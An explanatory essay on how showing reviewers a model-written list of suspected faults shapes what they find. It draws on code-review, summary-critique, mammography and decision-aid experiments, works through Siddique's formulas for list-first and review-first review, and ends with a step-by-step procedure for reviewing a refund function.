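On average, developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points in a final review. The mean counts in the table give a lower share, 81%, which suggests that developers deleted a larger share of the longer reviews. Subtracting the points they kept from the total leaves 4.7 that they added themselves, compared with 7.7 in an unaided review. Some of this drop is harmless, since developers don't need to write down issues already on the list.

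Two developers who had not taken part rated the seriousness of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the extra issues that unaided developers found and 1.6 for the extra ones from GPT-4. The raters often differed by a point, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little, but GPT-4's extra issues were clearly less serious than the issues it missed.

The final reviews in all three conditions covered about the same amount of code, but unaided developers commented on different places from one another, while those who started from GPT-4's review stayed close to the lines it had mentioned. A company that assigns two reviewers to each change would lose some of the benefit if both started from the same list. Capture–recapture would also become less reliable, because the list, as well as the number of faults, would affect how much the reviewers' findings overlap.

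Reviews with a list took longer, although the differences were not statistically significant. Developers with the complete list spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote a review from scratch. Developers with a list still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

### How much the experiment proves

The equal medians have two possible causes. GPT-4's review may have narrowed the developers' search, or it may have listed obvious issues. If it had listed only issues that the developers would have found anyway, they would have ended at 50% however widely they searched. If it had listed issues at random and they had searched as usual, they would have ended at about 71%, because they would have found half of the 58% it missed. The clustering of comments supports a narrower search, but it doesn't show how much each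 cause contributed.

The experiment was also small, with 24 reviews in each condition, and Tufano and colleagues warn that this may be too few. In their statistical model, GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error runs from halving the odds to doubling them. A developer who would find 50% of the issues unaided could find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with GPT-4's review.

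The complete list produced a much clearer result. Developers kept all or nearly all of its items and reported nearly all the planted issues. Since every item was true, this shows that they would accept a good list, but not whether they could recognise a bad one. Testing their judgement would have required a list with convincing false items.

GPT-4 was also reviewing other people's programs, so the developers got an outside view that they would not get from a list written by the model that wrote the code.

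### Newer models and older reviewers

Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with a model from 2025 or 2026, and GPT-4's 42% is now a poor guide to what a model can find. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), models that reviewed benchmark programs accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. When they rejected a buggy program, their explanation nearly always identified the planted change, as judged by other models.

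The same reviewers wrongly rejected 14% to 16% of correct programs when they had to explain their decisions. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, a person checking the rejections would see about 10 justified ones and, at the 16% rate, about 14 false ones. That person would miss very few bugs, but more than half of the programs they checked would be correct.

Finding a planted bug in a small program is also easier than finding everything a colleague might object to. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Three AI reviewers received changes to these files, along with the rest of the project. People had raised 1,912 concerns about the changes. The best AI reviewer raised 3.9% of those concerns, and all three together raised 6.9%.

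Human and AI reviewers tended to look for different things. People pointed out something missing in 24.6% of their comments, compared with 5.4% for the AI reviewers, who commented far more on formatting. The absence of the company's 14-day refund rule is the kind of problem that people raised. A newer model's list might describe every fault in the existing lines and still leave this one out. If such a list also narrows what the reviewer looks for, the company loses the comments it most needs from a person.

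In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company tried one tool that gave them a model's review at the start and another that answered when they asked. They mostly preferred to start with the model's review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them find more faults, because people might like an aid even when it makes them miss something, as marks on a mammogram can make readers miss a cancer.

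In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. Some passages were labelled as written by a model, although people had written all of the code. The practitioners looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The study didn't count the faults they found, so we don't know whether the extra time was useful.

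### When critiques led people to more flaws

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques, which seems to contradict the result with code. Participants read a passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and had to write down as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques by a model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them, and could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

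When reviewing model-written summaries, unaided participants found a flaw in 54% of cases and assisted participants in 78%. The assisted participants also rated the summaries lower, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but they also found a greater number of serious ones. They took slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write.

These increases could have come from people accepting whatever the model suggested. The researchers therefore asked writers to produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. The writers later checked whether the participants had found it. Unaided participants found 27% of these flaws, and assisted ones found 45%.

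The writers also judged whether each of the other criticisms was valid. They accepted 73% of those from unaided participants and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the critiques had not noticeably lowered the quality of the criticisms. But because assisted participants wrote more, the number of invalid criticisms per summary rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39, while the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

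### Reconciling the two experiments

The two experiments contradict each other less when compared on the same measure, the number of problems reported. The developers who started from GPT-4's review reported 11.8 issues instead of 7.7, an increase of 53%. Help from a model increased the number of criticisms of the summaries by almost the same percentage.

In both experiments, people who were given a list also contributed fewer flaws of their own. Saunders and colleagues report that assisted participants adopted about as many critiques from the model as unaided participants wrote in total. If an unaided participant found ten flaws, an assisted one would have found about 15, with about ten from the model and five of their own. The developers' own contribution fell from 7.7 issues to 4.7. As before, part of the drop must be flaws that people would have found themselves but did not need to write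 down because the model had already listed them.

The remaining difference is in the planted faults. Assistance raised the share found from 27% to 45% for summaries but left it at 50% for code. The developers already found half of the planted faults without help, so GPT-4 could help only by pointing out the other half, and it missed most of the planted faults. The people reading summaries missed 73% without help, so there was more for a model to add.

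People who check fluent text without help often find few of its faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. A failure list can help such reviewers more than it can help those who would find most of the faults alone.

The tasks also required different kinds of reading. The passages behind the summaries were long, and the researchers had told participants to read only as much as they needed. If a critique said that the summary omitted a character, participants could go back to a paragraph they had skipped. The developers could read their short programs in full and run them.

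The source of the comments also differed. Saunders and colleagues had trained their model to write critiques, using examples from the same group of people who later took part in the experiment, while GPT-4 received a one-sentence request. A better request might have produced a better review from the same model.

Counting only correct objections can make a list look more useful than it is, because people who object to more things will be right more often by luck. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes readers who reviewed mammograms on which others had missed a cancer. Among patients whose cancers showed only minimal signs, the software's marks raised the share the readers called back from 22.3% to 30.7%. The share of healthy women they called back rose by almost as much, from 16.9% to 23.9%. The readers had become more willing to call women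 back, but probably not much better at seeing these cancers.

Comments may also widen a search. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code, some of them after seeing existing comments. The comments helped those reviewers find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. A model that points out the rounding of yen might likewise prompt a reviewer to ask what else differs between countries and think of time zones.

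### Attention, trust, missing ideas and time

A list can lead a reviewer to miss an unlisted fault. Suppose the list for the refund function names the fixed divisor and the rounding of yen, and the reviewer doesn't notice that the function also ignores the discount. The table shows four ways the list could have led to this and what an experimenter might observe in each case.

| Cause | What the reviewer does | What an experimenter might observe |
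|---|---|---|
| Attention | Studies the lines on dates and rounding and skims the one that uses the price | Little time spent on the price line |
| Trust | Assumes that the model would have listed any serious fault, and stops | A shorter search when the list seems to come from a better model |
| Missing ideas | Reads the price line carefully but never wonders which price it uses | Ordinary time on the price line, but no question about discounts |
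| False alarms | Uses up the available time on listed items that turn out to be wrong | Most of the review spent on the list |

The most consistent evidence is that a list changes where reviewers look. Developers commented near the lines that GPT-4 had mentioned, and readers of mammograms examined marked spots more often. A correct item helps by drawing attention to a problem, so a list can't have this benefit without some risk that reviewers will miss problems elsewhere.

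Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a reviewer "corrects" a leap-year calculation that was right. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed both errors in aviation and in monitoring tasks.

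The mammogram readers made errors that fit both descriptions. False marks made them more likely to take a harmless spot for cancer, and missing marks made them less likely to detect a real one. But a reader who misses a cancer can seem to have trusted the marks too much when their attention was elsewhere. Having a list hardly changed the developers' confidence, and credibility played no part in the fault-tree error. These results give some reason to doubt that trust is the main cause, although neither experiment measured how much people trusted a model.

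The fault-tree experiments provide the best evidence for missing ideas and explain why careful reading may not be enough. The line that multiplies by the price looks wrong only to someone who remembers that some customers pay less, and a list about dates and currencies keeps the reviewer thinking about those subjects instead. A support agent who hears about discounts every day might notice the problem anyway, much as the incomplete diagram misled the mechanics somewhat less than it misled the students.

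False alarms take time even when the reviewer judges every one correctly. If each item on the earlier twelve-item list takes five minutes to check, the whole list takes an hour, including 35 minutes on the seven false items. A reviewer with only an hour has no time left to look for anything else. The two-item list would take ten minutes and leave 50 for an independent search.

Too many false alarms can also make people stop using a warning system, which researchers call disuse. Radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's study rejected 97.4% of the software's marks and still found more cancers with its help, so frequent false alarms do not always lead to disuse. But a radiologist can dismiss many marks by looking at the image again. A reviewer who has to set up a test account for each suspected fault in the refund function may give up much sooner and leave the correct items at the end of the list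 unread.

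## When and how to show the list to reviewers

A failure list will draw a reviewer's attention, but a company can choose when the reviewer sees it, what it contains, and what the reviewer has to do before relying on it. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mostly on medical images and simple decisions and rarely on code.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What happens | Main risk |
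|---|---|---|
| List-first | The reviewer reads the model's list, then examines the work | The reviewer searches mainly where the list points |
| Review-first | The reviewer examines the work and writes down its faults, then reads the model's list | The reviewer dismisses correct items that conflict with a judgement already made |
| Independent work, merged | The reviewer and the model each write a list, and a third person combines them | The review takes more people's time |
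| Reviewer's list, extended | The reviewer writes a list and gives it to the model, which adds to it | The model repeats the reviewer's ideas |

Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* compares three of these arrangements but not review-first. It also includes another in which the model only does chores such as formatting and filling in templates, and so produces no failure list.

### A formula for list-first review

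The "competence shadow" is the part of the problem that a reviewer no longer considers after reading a model's analysis. Siddique estimates its cost with a formula that uses five quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- Q is the share of all faults that the list and the reviewer find between them.
- q_AI is the share that the list names, which is its recall.
- q_h is the share that the reviewer would find with no list and enough time.
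- α is the fraction of that ability the reviewer keeps, after reading the list, for finding faults that are not on it.
- γ is the fraction that remains when the reviewer has less time than the job needs.

Take any one fault. The list names it with probability q_AI, and the formula assumes that the reviewer then keeps it. The list omits it with probability 1 − q_AI, and the reviewer then finds it with probability α × γ × q_h. Adding the two cases gives

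Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × α × γ × q_h

In Siddique's example, the reviewer would find 85% of the faults alone and the model names 65%. The value of α is 0.168, the product of three guesses. The reviewer can still think of 80% of the possible failures, spends 30% of the effort looking beyond the list, and keeps 70% of any findings that the list does not support. The value of γ is 0.6, as when a manager cuts 40 hours of analysis to 24. Then

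Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

The reviewer and the model together find 68% of the faults, fewer than the reviewer would find alone with enough time.

Siddique chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 0.68 is therefore a result of guesses, not evidence that lists do harm. The formula counts only the faults found, so a list full of false alarms scores as well as a precise one unless the false alarms use up time.

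### How good the list has to be

List-first review does no harm if Q is at least as large as q_h. Solving for q_AI gives

q_AI ≥ q_h × (1 − α × γ) / (1 − α × γ × q_h)

Siddique gives the result as 0.74, but the formula yields 0.764 / 0.914, or 0.84. A list with a recall of 74% would raise Q only to 0.76, well below 0.85. Under these assumptions, the list has to be almost as good as the reviewer.

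The comparison with independent work also needs correcting for the number of reviewers. Siddique compares one reviewer who reads the list first, and scores 0.68, with three who work independently and merge their findings with the model's, and score 0.88. Some of that gap comes from the two extra people.

| Arrangement | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| List-first | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Independent work, merged | 0.84 | 0.88 |

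Independent work still leads by about 15 points with equal numbers. But its score for one reviewer is 0.84, slightly below the 0.85 that the reviewer would get alone. This makes no sense, because merging can't remove faults the reviewer has already found. The score is lower because Siddique applies a deduction of 0.12 for faults that everyone misses, and applies it only to independent work. With the same deduction, a reviewer without a model would score about 0.78.

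### What happens when time is short

For a reviewer's list that the model extends, Siddique uses

Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × a × (1 − r) × q_AI

where a is the share of the model's correct additions that the reviewer accepts, and r is how far the reviewer's list narrows the model's search. With a at 0.7 and r at 0.3, Q is 0.90. In review-first review the model never sees the reviewer's list, so r is 0 and Q rises to 0.92.

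These formulas leave out γ, although Siddique writes that a shortage of time affects the other arrangements too. The table includes γ by multiplying every q_h by 0.6.

| Arrangement with one reviewer | Enough time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| List-first | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent work, merged | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Reviewer's list, extended | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Review-first | 0.92 | 0.73 |

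List-first review ranks last when the reviewer has enough time. When time is short, it does about as well as extending the reviewer's list, and much better than the reviewer alone. Merging does best when time is short, partly because its formula assumes that whoever merges the lists keeps every correct item.

Reviewers in a hurry may also rely on the list more, but the formula keeps α fixed and so leaves this out. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who saw an AI's estimate moved their own about halfway towards it, and they appeared to move further under time pressure.

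Review-first depends on a, the share of correct items the reviewer accepts, and 0.7 may be too high. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei et al., 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions must have been wrong, so this isn't a direct measure of a. But if a were as low as 0.166, review-first would score 0.87 with enough time, barely better than no list.

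### A rough check against real reviewers

The code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues allows a rough check on α × γ, although neither they nor Siddique make this calculation. Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues with or without GPT-4's reviews, which named 42% on average. Writing x for α × γ,

0.50 = 0.42 + 0.58 × x × 0.50

which gives an x of about 0.28. Siddique's example uses 0.10. Nobody cut the developers' time, so the fairer comparison may be with α alone, which is 0.168. Either way, the developers seem to have kept more of their own ability than Siddique assumes. With an x of 0.28, the example's Q rises from 0.68 to 0.73, and the recall that the list needs falls from 84% to 80%.

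This is a rough figure because it mixes a mean with two medians. The issues that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, in which case the list itself did less damage than an x of 0.28 suggests. The experiment was small too, and its margin of error would allow any x from 0 to about 0.8.

### Showing the list late

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on timing. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's predictions from the start, and eight had to record their own answers before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the predictions from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Recording an answer first took no extra time, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image.

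However, the late group rarely changed its answers, revising only 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. That was a poor policy, because the AI was right 94% of the time and the radiologists about 90%. On findings that experts usually agree about, the late group did better when the AI was wrong (66% correct, compared with 62%) and slightly worse when the AI was right (94%, compared with 96%). The two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy was about the same in both groups.

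*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which doctors revised their answers more readily. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion before giving their own answers scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, doctors scored 75%. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12.

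The form of the advice may explain why these doctors changed their answers and the radiologists did not. The radiologists saw a flag and a percentage, while the doctors usually got a written comparison of their reasoning with the AI's, including criticism of both. A failure list that gives a reason for each item and a way to check it is closer to the advice the doctors got.

Everett and colleagues also found that showing the model the human's answers influenced its own, even though they had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering what the doctor had written. In a sample of cases where the model had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any. If the reviewer of the refund function gives the model a list about dates, it may return more items about dates. Having the model write its list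 without seeing the reviewer's avoids this.

Hiding the list until the reviewer asks for it is a milder measure. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written repairs, because they felt obliged to check them. When Meta collapsed the repairs by default, the extra time disappeared. Collapsing the failure list might similarly protect the reviewer's first reading, though some reviewers would never open it.

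Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automated review only after the reviewer has submitted comments. They did not test this, and nobody seems to have compared showing a list of code faults before the reviewer comments with showing it afterwards. The medical trials support showing it afterwards to reduce anchoring, but not to find more faults overall.

### Making reviewers think first

Asking people to decide before they see a suggestion is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so people can't accept advice without some thought. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three kinds in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it, helped by a simulated AI that identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some had to answer first, some had to click to see the suggestion,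 and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three kinds of forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped, but people with no AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no evidence that answering first works better than a short delay. Over all the questions, forcing made no difference to the score. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people less willing to follow correct suggestions.

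Later tests were less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A plain warning at the right moment lowered the share of the chatbot's recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63%, which was not significantly different from the share with no warning.

A company could also require reviewers to add faults of their own before they close a review. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule, but Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with a planted error. One group first considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, and another identified the assumptions behind each step.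 The "what if" group accepted faulty work most often and the assumptions group least often, but neither differed significantly from participants who were asked no question. Participants still rated the "what if" question as more helpful. In an adjusted analysis of accuracy, the order of the two groups was reversed, so the advantage of asking about assumptions is uncertain.

Requiring three extra faults would probably produce three weak ones. A specific question seems better, such as what the line that uses the price assumes about the customer, because it at least points towards the ignored discount.

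These experiments mostly concern bad advice, which a person can reject. A failure list does more damage through its omissions, and making people think harder about the listed items won't necessarily reveal the missing ones. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* also reports that Buçinca's participants disliked being forced to think harder, although professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate it better.

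### Checks for each item and a record of the gaps

With a runnable check, confirming an item takes less effort than accepting it on trust. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, an AI that was sometimes wrong helped people find the shortest path through a network or correct short texts. A partial explanation, meant to make them think, reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but a full explanation reduced it more. By the same logic, a reviewer should get the exact dates to enter and the refund to expect, rather than a hint.

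Checks also leave the reviewer more time to look for faults that aren't on the list. If they cut the time per item on the twelve-item list from five minutes to one, the list takes 12 minutes instead of an hour, which frees 48 minutes.

The list could also state what the model did not examine. This has not been tested directly, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that a general warning about missing items does little good. A specific statement, such as "I did not have the refund terms or the code that makes the payment," gives the reviewer somewhere to look. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. A company that has tested its lists could print the result at the top, for example that similar lists included six of ten known faults and missed every discount error.

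### Planted defects as a test of attention

A company can measure how much a list narrows its reviewers' search by planting faults in copies of old code and keeping those faults off the list. It gives the copies to two groups of similar reviewers, one of which reads the list first. If the group without the list finds 20 of 40 planted faults and the group with it finds 8, x is 8/20, or 0.4, measured on the company's own staff instead of guessed. Both groups search for the same faults, so the difficulty of the faults doesn't distort this result, though it may have distorted the rough calculation above.

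No study has yet shown that regular tests of this kind keep reviewers attentive. They might, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with accountability. But reviewers could learn to look for the kinds of fault their employer tends to plant. The company must also keep the altered copies separate from the code it releases.

### A list from another model

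A second model can find faults that the first one missed, as in Song's experiment, but only if it is capable. In that experiment, a review by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, was no better than a fresh review by the model that had written the work. A different model also raises false alarms of its own. About 9% of the false alarms from other developers' models came from gaps in those models' knowledge, and most of these were reports that a real tool or feature did not exist.

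People and models overlap even less in the issues they raise. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that human reviewers had made about the same code. About 40% of the many other issues it raised were worth attention. This is a good reason to merge a person's list with a model's, but not to replace one with the other.

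A second model's approval is weak evidence that work is ready. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. The models could write and run their own tests. Of the 90 changes, 55 were wrong but had passed the usual tests. The largest model accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate for any model at any setting.

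The same reviewers rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews, and when they rejected a wrong change, they usually named the real defect. An objection from such a reviewer is therefore worth checking. Some of the mistaken approvals may be excusable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked.

### When the list should come first

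A reviewer with ten minutes for an hour's work can't usefully search the whole function. Checking the suspicions already on the list, starting with those that would do the most harm if true, is a better use of the time than finding whatever problems happen to be near the top of the file.

The list should also come first when the reviewer knows much less than the model. If a new employee would find 30% of the faults alone and the list names 65%, Siddique's formulas give 0.67 for list-first review and 0.62 for review-first, even with enough time. List-first review scores higher because the formulas assume that people accept every correct item they see at the start but only 70% of those they see later. Everett and colleagues found some support for showing a strong model's output first. The AI alone scored at least as well as doctors did with its help, and doctors who saw its opinion first scored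 about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. An inexperienced reviewer may also accept false items, which makes runnable checks more important.

The remaining case is a list from a model with proven high recall. If tests on similar functions show that the model's lists include 90% of the known faults, list-first review scores 0.91 in Siddique's example, even when reviewers are short of time. Review-first would score 0.94, but only after a full unaided review. The tests have to resemble the current job, which the mammogram readers' earlier experience with their software did not.

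### A procedure for the refund function

Review-first suits an experienced reviewer who has about an hour for the first review of the refund function, with its original six faults.

1. The reviewer asks the model for a failure list in a new session, based on the delivered code and the original request. The model has to go through the 20 slots, give a check for each item and state which documents and code it did not have. The reviewer leaves the list unopened.

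2. Before reading the code, the reviewer reads the request and the company's refund terms, writes out the steps and works out a few refunds by hand, such as the $21.00 due to the customer with 21 days of January left. If the terms promised a full refund in the first 14 days, the reviewer would discover it here and change the expected amounts.

3. The reviewer spends about 25 minutes reading and running the code, then saves a list of suspected faults. It has three: the fixed divisor, the ignored discount and the error for periods that begin on 31 January.

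4. The reviewer opens the model's list and runs the check for every item, including those that seem wrong. The list names the fixed divisor, the rounding of yen, the London date and a failure to allow for leap years. The last is false. For a period from 15 February to 15 March 2028, a cancellation on 20 February leaves 24 days, and the function counts 24. The reviewer records this result as the reason for rejecting the item.

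5. The reviewer compares the confirmed items. Each list has three real faults and only the divisor is on both, so five faults are known. Chapman's version of the capture–recapture formula gives a total of seven. The numbers are far too small for a reliable estimate, but they are a reason to search again. The reviewer turns to the slots that neither list has filled. Under "count unused days, wrong value", the reviewer enters a cancellation dated before the period began and gets a refund larger than the price.

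6. The reviewer sends back all six faults, each with its check. A programmer also has to change the program that calls the function so that it supplies the amount the customer paid.

7. When the repaired version arrives, the reviewer runs every check again, whatever the model reports as fixed, and adds a period that runs from the middle of January to the middle of February. This catches a repair that divides by the length of the wrong month. The reviewer then gets a fresh list from a different model, based on the new code, and checks its items too.

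8. The reviewer signs off on a named version and records the checks that it passed and anything that nobody examined. The payment code is still on that record, so someone has to send the same cancellation twice from a test account before release, or a manager has to accept the risk of paying a refund twice. The company keeps the reviewer's list and both of the model-written ones. When a customer complains about a refund, it looks up whether any of them named the fault and adds the complaint to the documents that the next model will receive.
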